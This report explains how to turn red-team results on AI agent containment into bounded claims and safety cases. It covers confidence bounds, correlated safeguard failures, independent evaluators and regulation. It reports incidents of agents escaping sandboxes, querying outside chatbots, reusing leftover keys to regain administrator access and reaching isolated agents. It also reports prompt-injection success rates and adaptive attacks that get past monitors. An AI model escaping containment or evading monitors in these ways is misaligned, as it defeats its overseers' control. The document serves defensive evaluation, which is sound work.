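The bound carries 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being secure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the two-sided version of this calculation to language models, points out that a sample with no harmful outputs gives a lower bound of zero. The true rate could therefore be anything from zero to the upper bound.

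The first row of the table matches the container benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, which ran each model five times per task. When a model failed all five runs at one of the hardest tasks, its true success rate on that task could still have been as high as 45%. Pooling the five hardest tasks gives 25 runs and lowers the bound to 11%, but that bound applies to the average success rate across five different weaknesses. For a real container with one of those weaknesses, the 45% bound is the relevant one.

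### From one run to a fleet

A small breach rate per run can become a large risk when an operator runs many agents. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in 10,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

After 15,000 clean test runs, the breach rate could still be as high as about 1 in 5,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 runs would have an 86% chance of at least one breach. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet has less than a 5% chance of any breach, the operator needs about 58 clean test runs for every run in operation, or about 584,000 for a fleet of 10,000.

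Engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* notes that a quantitative approach to risk calls for a rigorous demonstration that software meets its dependability requirements, and that developers of the most critical software usually don't provide one.

The arithmetic also applies to one attacker who keeps trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. If each email from a supplier had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a supplier who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because the competitors could see the whole conversation and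 their attempts weren't independent.

Real inputs vary in risk. If input i has probability pᵢ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), and a few unusually dangerous inputs can account for most of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast the risk over many prompts from a small test. They estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if none of the sampled answers was harmful. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to a larger number of prompts. When they forecast the risk over 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

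That method could help the purchasing department estimate how often a hidden instruction will sway its model. It is less useful for a network rule, which either drops a given connection or lets it through. The method also assumes that real inputs resemble the test inputs and that attackers don't adapt.

### What the bound takes for granted

The formula assumes each run is a random draw from a fixed population of attacks. But attackers choose what to send, so the formula's bound holds only for the kind of attacker and the conditions tested.

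For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around an open chat model and tried to make it produce harmful text. One safeguard, which blocks prompts with statistically unnatural wording, stopped all 100 prompts that carried a computer-generated suffix. That result alone would give a bound of 3% on the attack success rate. But the same safeguard stopped none of 100 fluent English prompts produced by a different search. Their best safeguard, a separate guard model, let through 3% of the fluent attacks but 19% of those from another attacker with one-thirtieth of the search budget. The chatbot had no tools, but an agent's operator could not detect the same problem from the formula.

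Adaptive search also breaks the assumption that attacks are independent. When Deep and colleagues tested their output filter, the attacker ran three campaigns and, within each, carried the five best messages from each round into the next. Treating the 15,000 attacks as independent would give a bound of 0.02% per attack. Counting each campaign as one run gives n = 3 and a bound of 63% on the chance that a campaign succeeds. Both figures leave out the encoded leaks that the scoring program couldn't detect.

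In the same study, the bound failed for the prompt with security rules at both ends. One leak in the first 250 attacks put the upper bound on its leak rate at about 1.9%, but the rate over all 277 rounds was 3.8% because the attacker had learned what worked.

Repeated attempts can depend on one another even without a learning algorithm. If a supplier's first 199 emails fail and the 200th succeeds, the supplier can send that email again. In the competition with 464 participants, attacks that had beaten the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. Similarly, if agents can share state by leaving notes for one another, as OpenAI's did, 1,000 runs may amount to one long attack.

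The opposite error is to count one test many times. Testing a network rule with the same request 300 times gives roughly one piece of evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how many different attacks the rule has been tested against.

A larger budget can raise the success rate, as it did in the container benchmark, so the bound applies only to the number of tokens or hours the attackers had. Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to bring out what the model can do, also makes the bound too low. If a model refuses or gives up in 240 of 300 clean runs, at most 60 runs tested the safeguard, and the bound rises from 1.0% to 4.9%.

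### Why test evidence expires

A test result describes the versions the team attacked. An operator can freeze its own harness and network rules, but the provider of a rented model may change the model without telling anyone.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how well language models judge proposed agent actions. In 50 of 112 batches for one judge, the provider served an older model than the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded the model version for each call. A claim that lapses "when the model changes" is therefore reliable only if the operator accurately records which model answered.

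Upgrading the model can change the result substantially. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 3.8% of the 560 actions it should have blocked, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17.0%. The newer model also raised false alarms on 1% of harmless actions instead of 20%, so a user might well have experienced the upgrade as an improvement. An operator who tested the approval step with the older model and then upgraded would have been relying on a result that no longer applied.

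If the purchasing department changes its model but not its network rule, earlier tests of the rule with human attackers still provide some evidence about the rule, though the new model may be a better attacker than anyone in those tests. The runs with the old model provide little evidence of how often the new one will try to escape, so the department should repeat them with the new model before deploying it.

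A claim also needs an expiry date, because researchers publish new flaws and attackers get better models even if the operator's systems stay the same. There is no formula for the 90 days in the purchasing department's claim, but the speed at which a newer model saturated the container benchmark suggests that 90 days is already a long time for a claim about skilled attackers.

### When two safeguards fail together

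When tests give only a weak bound on a safeguard's failure rate, operators often add another safeguard. If two safeguards each fail 5% of the time and fail independently, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If a single fault can disable both, the joint failure rate can be as high as 5%, in which case the second safeguard adds no protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for the cases in between. With failure rates p₁ and p₂, the joint rate is

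p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. For two safeguards that each fail 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.43 gives a joint rate of 2.3%, about nine times the independent figure.

Reliability engineers often model the shared cause separately instead. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, considers two barriers with independent failure rates q₁ and q₂ and a probability q꜀ that one cause defeats both. The probability that both fail is q꜀ + (1 − q꜀)q₁q₂. If q₁ and q₂ are both 5%, a shared cause with a probability of 1% raises the joint failure rate from 0.25% to about 1.25%. The shared cause then accounts for about 80% of the risk, and even perfecting one of the barriers against independent failures would only lower the joint rate to 1%.

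Assuming that layers fail independently causes a larger error when there are more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion, if their failures were independent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a single cause defeating all ten would make that estimate too low by a factor of about ten million.

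In the purchasing department, one administrator account may be able to change both the network rule and the package mirror, or one engineer may have configured both based on the same misunderstanding of what the mirror does. The two safeguards would then be less independent than they look. The mail filter and the approval classifier share a less visible weakness, since both are language models and the same wording may fool both.

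Yang's measurements support that last worry. The study used 174 fixed rules and four language models as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4% of harmful actions. The rules and one of those two judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Choosing a judge from another company made little difference wherever Yang had a clean record of the model version.

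A better score for one safeguard doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Adding rules for cloud services cut the fixed rules' miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But the added rules stopped no harmful action that had got past any group of three judges, because the judges had already caught the cases these rules caught.

These results don't show that fixed rules plus one model are enough. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in one set of cases they weren't written for. Only seven harmful actions got past both the rules and the judge, which is too few to establish that the two fail independently. The tests also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches and then focus on fooling the judge. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past several detectors, even when the detectors were combined.

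### Measuring dependence

A test can measure dependence between safeguards directly if every safeguard faces the same attacks. The team runs each safeguard with the others switched off and records which attacks it misses. For each pair, the team then compares the share of attacks that both miss with the product of their separate miss rates. A joint miss rate well above that product is evidence of dependence.

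The attacks must be the same because attacks optimised separately against each safeguard don't show whether a single attack could get past both. One email might fool the mail filter and another the approval classifier, while no single email fools both. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that some harmful requests are easier to achieve than others, which makes any two safeguards appear to fail together. Two separate runs of the same attack on their unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than the measurement error, so the experiment doesn't show that the safeguards themselves caused the shared failures.

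The team then also has to attack the whole system, because one safeguard can change the input that later ones receive, and an attacker can look for inputs that get past all of them. In every comparison precise enough to tell, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that combining separate measurements underestimated how often attacks on the assembled system succeeded. This test also needs a large sample. Confirming a joint failure rate below 0.25% takes about 1,200 clean runs, and those runs have the same limits as any others.

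For structural safeguards, deliberately breaking one is often quicker than estimating how their failures are correlated. The purchasing team could let the replica's mirror fetch any address and check whether a separate rule on the mirror's own connection still stops the traffic. It could then give the attacker the mirror's administrator password and see what else that password gives access to. If the password gives access to both safeguards, the team has found a shared cause of failure.

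The way a test counts warnings can also hide how much a safeguard depends on a human reviewer. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. It missed 1.4% if a referral counts as stopping the action and 9.8% if it doesn't. For the purchasing agent, the right figure depends on how reliably the clerk stops the harmful actions referred to them, even when tired.

### Evidence that repetition can't supply

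More runs with the same attacker mostly repeat the same attacks. Three other kinds of evidence can make a clean result more convincing.

**Coverage of attack routes.** If 250 runs are clean but only 12 of them tried to misuse the mirror, the bound is 1.2% per run for the whole test but 22% for attempts through the mirror. The team should therefore use the records to count attempts against each of the five statements behind "it has no internet access", which cover direct connections, name lookups, addresses fetched by the mirror, messages left on the mirror, and outgoing mail.

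Software testers can estimate what remains untried. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, and Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what assurance a fuzzing campaign provides if it exposes no bugs. *STADS* (2018) proposes measuring how often the campaign still finds new behaviour, just as an ecologist uses the rate at which new species are found to judge how much of a forest remains unexplored. After 100 hours of one campaign, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path through the program was about 2 in 100 million.

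The simplest such estimate, named after Good and Turing, divides the number of routes seen exactly once by the number of runs. If ten routes appeared only once in the 250 runs, the chance that the next run will try a new route is about 4%, and the team has probably stopped too early. A low figure would show only that these attackers had run out of ideas, and another attacker might have different ones.

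If attackers find a planted flaw (a positive control), that shows they can find a flaw of that kind, but not how reliably. By the same formula used for clean runs, attackers who find five out of five comparable flaws could still be missing up to 45% of such flaws. Planting several flaws of different kinds is more informative than planting one.

Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of every defence in the system. They tested MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice and compares its tool calls, on an agent built with Llama 3.3 70B. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. A clean result against informed attackers also covers less informed attackers of similar skill, but the reverse isn't true.

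### The claim for the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing department carries out its one-page plan and gets these results, which are invented:

| Part of the test | Result | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-free model, 200 hostile emails | No breach; found the planted mirror flaw | 1.5% per email |
| Production model, 50 impossible tasks | No breach; missed the planted flaw | 5.8% per task |
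| Two testers, 80 hours, all design documents | No breach; found the planted flaw; tried all five routes | None, because hours aren't independent runs |

The department's original claim concerned a supplier who can send 200 emails. If each email had a 1.5% chance of causing a breach, 200 emails would have a 95% chance of causing at least one. The figure is 95% because the test imitated one such supplier, and one clean campaign always gives a bound of 95%. Lowering the bound to 5% by repetition alone would take 59 clean campaigns of 200 emails each, or 11,800 emails.

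The number of clean emails adds very little support to the claim, because the same container and network rule apply to every email. If those have no exploitable flaw, the 200th email is no more dangerous than the first. Most of the support comes from the structure of the system and from the testers' ability to find such a flaw if one exists.

The production model missed the planted flaw, so under the plan its clean result is inconclusive. The department can still argue that the testers had at least as much access as the agent and were trying harder. That argument is weaker if the agent is a better hacker than the testers.

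With these results, the department could reasonably write:

Two testers and a model that does not refuse requests tried to exchange data between the container and stand-ins for outside machines. The testers had administrator rights, all design documents and 80 hours, and they tried direct connections, name lookups, the mirror and the mailbox tool. The model worked from 200 hostile emails. Neither the testers nor the model succeeded, though both found a flaw planted in the mirror when given the same budget. The department therefore expects the container to resist a supplier of similar skill, knowledge and effort. It does not claim a breach rate below 1.5% per email, or any rate for the production model on impossible tasks. The claim does not cover deception of staff, hardware side channels, or attacks on the mail service, cloud host or model provider. It applies only to the recorded versions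 and lapses after 90 days or after any change to the model, harness or mirror configuration.

The original claim was that code in the container "cannot" exchange data with outside machines, but the test doesn't prove that this is impossible. If the department needs to make that claim, it has to change the design, for example by removing the container's network, and then base the claim on the design and its assumptions.

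### What a failed attack establishes

No number of failed attacks proves a system secure. Nasr and colleagues accept this about their own field and write that all an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

A failed attack can still change the estimated chance of a flaw. Suppose that before the test, the department thinks there is a 20% chance that its container has a flaw a skilled supplier could exploit. If the testers would find such a flaw 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to just under 5%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. The 20% is a guess, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. How much a clean result proves depends mainly on the attackers' ability to find the flaws the operator fears, so the planted flaws, which measure that ability, matter more than another hundred runs.

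The failed attack also shows that two testers with known skills and access spent 80 hours on a recorded configuration and didn't get out. To succeed where they failed, a supplier would need more time, more skill or an idea they didn't have. A different team or a stronger model would test for those, but another 80 hours from the same two testers probably wouldn't, because they would tend to overlook any flaw they missed the first time.

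## Independent checks and the case for accepting a claim

The purchasing department now has a narrower claim and a record of failed attacks, but someone still has to decide whether the agent may start reading suppliers' email. The test results alone aren't enough, because the decision also depends on how much harm a breach would do and whether anyone has checked the reasoning.

A test can estimate a risk, but people have to decide how much of it is acceptable. Safety-critical industries make such decisions with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

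### From attack results to a risk estimate

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises an example safety case for a chat assistant whose users might try to misuse it. A hypothetical developer builds the case in three stages:

1. A red team attacks the safeguards and estimates how much effort a malicious user would need to get past them. Attacking every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the team can test them separately and combine the results.
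2. The developer puts that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how far the extra effort would reduce real misuse. The model also needs evidence about what the assistant can do and who might misuse it.
3. After release, the developer keeps measuring the risk, for example by paying people who report new ways past the safeguards. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes the deployment.

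A rough estimate for the purchasing department might assume 20 hostile suppliers a year. The two testers failed to get out in 80 hours. If one hostile supplier in 100 would work for longer than that, and all who did would succeed, the department should expect 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 breaches a year, or one every five years. If a leak of past orders would cost $30,000, the expected loss is $6,000 a year, which a manager can compare with the value of the clerk's time that the agent saves. All these numbers are invented, and the result assumes that no supplier is more skilled than the testers.

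Effort is a less stable measure for a sandbox than this calculation suggests. Finding a flaw in the package mirror might take months, but anyone who obtains a working attack might need only minutes to use it. Combining the results of separate tests is also risky, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that doing so underestimated how often attacks on the assembled system succeeded.

AISI also describes cases that don't depend on safeguards, such as an argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause unacceptable harm. For containment, the closest equivalent is giving the agent less that is worth stealing. If the department put only the past prices of the quoted items in the container, a breach would matter less and the case could rest on weaker evidence.

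### A safety case for the purchasing agent

The department's main claim could be that it may run the agent for the next 90 days, because a supplier is unlikely to break the containment and a breach would do limited damage. The claim rests on five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Withdraw the case if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier is unlikely to get data out of the container | The network rule and mirror design; failed attacks by two testers and a refusal-free model | The live container matches the replica | A daily regression test fails, or someone publishes a serious flaw in the mirror or container software |
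| The mailbox tool can read messages but not send them | Its permission settings; no test message reached an outside mailbox | The mail provider enforces those settings | Anyone widens the tool's permissions |
| The attackers could have found the kind of flaw the department fears | The testers and the refusal-free model found the planted flaw | The planted flaw was about as hard to find as a real one | A newer model finds planted flaws that these attackers miss |
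| A leak would do limited damage | The container holds past orders, but no passwords or means of payment | Nobody adds more sensitive data | The agent gains access to payments or other records |
| The system in use is the one the team tested | The log of model, harness and mirror versions | The model provider reports its versions accurately | A version changes, or 90 days pass |

The main claim depends on all five sub-claims being true. If the department were 95% confident in each, and the sub-claims were independent, it would be only about 77% confident (0.95⁵) in all five together. The third sub-claim deserves the most suspicion because it rests on a single planted flaw and someone's opinion of how hard that flaw was to find.

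The last column works only if a named person watches for each condition and can stop the agent without calling a meeting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a withdrawal of this kind. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring and user controls before it restored limited access. The department should do the same after a breach, because rerunning the old tests would miss the same problems again.

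### Safety cases before training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an advanced model learns by trial and error. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

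The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For containment, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes a recommendation to repeatedly attack the sandbox, the research infrastructure and the outer perimeter, using saved versions of the models in training. The guidelines also recommend attacking every service that the model could access, which would have put OpenAI's package mirror within the scope of a test. Using the models in training makes sense because the attacker is then about as capable as the agent it stands in for, although the test has to be repeated as training improves the agent.

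Under the proposal, as 卜 describes it in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new software flaw might invalidate the case, a prepared plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

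This is a real safety case process, with someone assigned to attack the argument and a condition for withdrawing it. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model finished. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026. thezvi's blog post *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as writing that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough, and that the problem lies in their culture as well as their rules.

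There is also some evidence that OpenAI will act on an unfavourable result. In the week of the proposal, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its authorised scope. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a huge improvement.

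The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover training but not deployment inside or outside the company. A business that uses a finished agent has to write its own safety case.

### Continuous testing

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident makes the strongest case for constant testing. OpenAI argues that when an invariant (a property that should always hold, such as a container having no path to the internet) is broken, a group of agents can find and exploit the failure very quickly. It therefore says organisations should have their own AI agents constantly trying to break their invariants. These agents can look for new attacks, while regression tests only repeat known ones.

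The frequency of testing affects how quickly a gap is found. Suppose a configuration change opens a gap at a random moment. A strong team that attacks every 90 days and always finds the gap will take 45 days on average. A weaker automated attacker that runs every night, with a 10% chance of finding the gap each time, will take ten nights on average. If the nightly chance is 1%, the automated attacker has just a 60% chance of finding the gap within 90 days. These nightly figures assume that each attempt is independent. An automated attacker with a blind spot could miss the same gap every time, so an operator needs both frequent automated attacks and periodic attacks by a strong team.

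The incident report included a plan of action, and OpenAI has since described some of the results:

| Promise in the August plan | What OpenAI has reported since |
|---|---|
| Technical controls stop high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service | In September, an agent slipped through a gap and queried a public chatbot. By November, frontier training ran without live internet access. |
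| Untrusted code runs in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network isolation | In August, many workloads were still paused until staff could move them to secured environments. By November, the design combined sandboxes, virtual machines and perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. |
| OpenAI's own models regularly attack its research environments | By November, teams of its strongest models were doing so continuously. |
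| Staff can find and stop dangerous evaluations quickly | By mid-August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. |

The September escape is the most informative entry. A month earlier, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) had reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them. OpenAI said at the time that a significant number of workloads remained paused. An agent still found a gap in the network controls after this work. This is a second case, after the rebuilt mirror, in which serious repairs didn't establish containment.

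OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), lists three goals for the red-teaming models: reaching the live internet, escaping security boundaries, and communicating with agents they should be isolated from. These are sensible targets because OpenAI's agents had done all three by July. An outsider would need the same details to judge a clean result as for any bounded test.

Continuous testing also requires thorough cleanup after each attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on the mirror, and used them to regain administrator access. A nightly automated attacker that leaves keys or code behind could likewise make the next real attack easier. The purchasing department should therefore run its automated attacker in a replica and rebuild the replica after each run. It should also plant a flaw in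 the replica from time to time to check that the attacker can still find one.

### What internal teams and contractors miss

An internal team can in principle see everything, but it shares the company's beliefs about where to look, and the company decides what to publish. To find cases of internet access in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs in which it believed access had been possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of runs that also had access. The company discovered them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, which hadn't yet reported anything. These runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months before the earliest case known until then.

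Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. This search provides much better evidence than the first because it depended less on anyone's idea of which tests were connected, but it still relied on one of Anthropic's own models to recognise an incident.

A contractor has skills that the company may lack, but it usually depends on the company for payment and knows only its own part of the pipeline. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in environments built by the same contractor, Irregular, so hiring a contractor to build a test environment shouldn't count as an independent check of it. For an independent check, someone other than the builder has to attack the environment.

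Government testers don't depend on the developer for payment, though they may need its cooperation. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent and succeeded about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. A software specialist working alone might have dismissed both flaws, so a test team for an agentic pipeline needs people who understand the model as well as people who understand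 the software.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November. The terms below come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi, 2026), *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro, 2026) and *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026).

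| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
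| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish some findings |

None of these assessments is about the sandbox or the network boundary. The assessors might come across a containment failure in the records, but none has the stated task of trying to break out. OpenAI could therefore receive four favourable reports and still have no outside evidence that its containment works.

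Apollo's team also has less access than an employee and can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap for a containment claim. In May, OpenAI staff noticed agents using the mirror in forbidden ways, and an outsider would be more likely to learn about this kind of behavior from a conversation than from a formal document. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

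Apollo's publication terms are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

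Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. It is hard to avoid having the developer pay when few others will, but a second commercial relationship gives the evaluator more to lose by publishing unfavorable findings. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

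Anthropic's planned METR review is a separate project. In July, Anthropic was discussing an investigation in which METR would have access to all the relevant transcripts and some access to the models. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reported in September that Anthropic and METR had signed an agreement covering all four incidents. In early October, Tom's Guide described the investigation as under way.

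METR has also published a separate review, which is easy to confuse with that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A review like this can find weak reasoning in a safety case, but it can't establish whether the evidence behind the case is true.

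An auditor, unlike an evaluator, compares what a company does with a standard. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September commits them to external auditors, but it is voluntary. The standard is unfinished. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. If the companies write the standard themselves, an outsider will need to check whether it requires anyone to attack a sandbox.

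### Duties to have safeguards and duties to test them

A rule that requires developers to contain their AI agents is much weaker than one that requires them to test the containment. OpenAI's research environment would probably have satisfied the weaker rule even before the Hugging Face attack. The three failed attempts to get out through the rebuilt mirror might also have satisfied a loosely worded duty to test, though the repair failed within a day. A useful legal duty would have to specify the attacker's access and budget, and which changes require a new test.

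Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing of those models. It also requires adequate cybersecurity protection for the models and their physical infrastructure, but it does not explicitly require adversarial testing of that infrastructure. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply.

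Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that under the EU rules OpenAI commits to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The integration condition suits agents well, since connecting a new tool can open a new way out of containment and a six-month review alone would be far too infrequent.

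Coverage of internal models is a weak point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the EU Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies its risk process to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so whether the process would have covered it depends on how OpenAI reads that exception.

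AI Central's commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that California's governor signed two bills in September 2026 that created the first state framework for independent AI auditing. Such a framework can make false or careless audits less likely, but it helps with containment only if someone is also required to commission an audit that includes the sandbox. AI Central objects that the remedies proposed that month, including embedded evaluators and a Senate bill, didn't address sandbox design or how companies run dangerous tests. OpenAI's training guidelines addressed both two weeks later, but no law requires the company to follow them.

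The law may change again soon. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Around 1 December, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. That would be closer to a duty to test, but the proposal does not settle how the requirement would be enforced, and its criteria for the first level focus on whether people can monitor the model. Federal legislation could also weaken existing duties. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi criticises a draft bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law.

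### How much to publish

Publishing a containment failure helps other operators look for the same one, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic. Publishing also helps attackers. The kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July was public, so they only had to download an exploit and adapt it to the machine they were on. The flaw had been published so that operators could protect their machines, but OpenAI hadn't yet protected that one.

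When a flaw can be repaired quickly, waiting to publish until it is fixed removes much of the conflict between disclosure and security. CAISI reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The public account came later and left out the details an attacker would need. A flaw in a network's design can take months to repair, and withholding the finding for that long leaves other operators with the same design exposed.

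Outside evaluators offer a partial solution, because they can examine records that would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic planned to release one lightly redacted transcript and withhold the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked, but it planned to share all of them with METR. However, each person who holds such records is another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

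Most of the information a reader needs to judge a containment test would give a real attacker little help. An operator can publish the red team's access, skills and budget, the number of attempts, the results of tests with planted flaws, and the kinds of attack routes the team tried. It can withhold working attacks and exact software versions until it has made the repairs. The container benchmark's runs with hints suggested that an operator can't rely on keeping the general design secret to protect the system.

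Published numbers are also of limited use if others can't reproduce them. In its December proposal, OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by how well models predict text. It released its own models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code. A containment result has the same weakness if the operator reports only "no breaches in 10,000 attacks". The purchasing department could avoid this by keeping its replica and letting a customer's own testers attack it.
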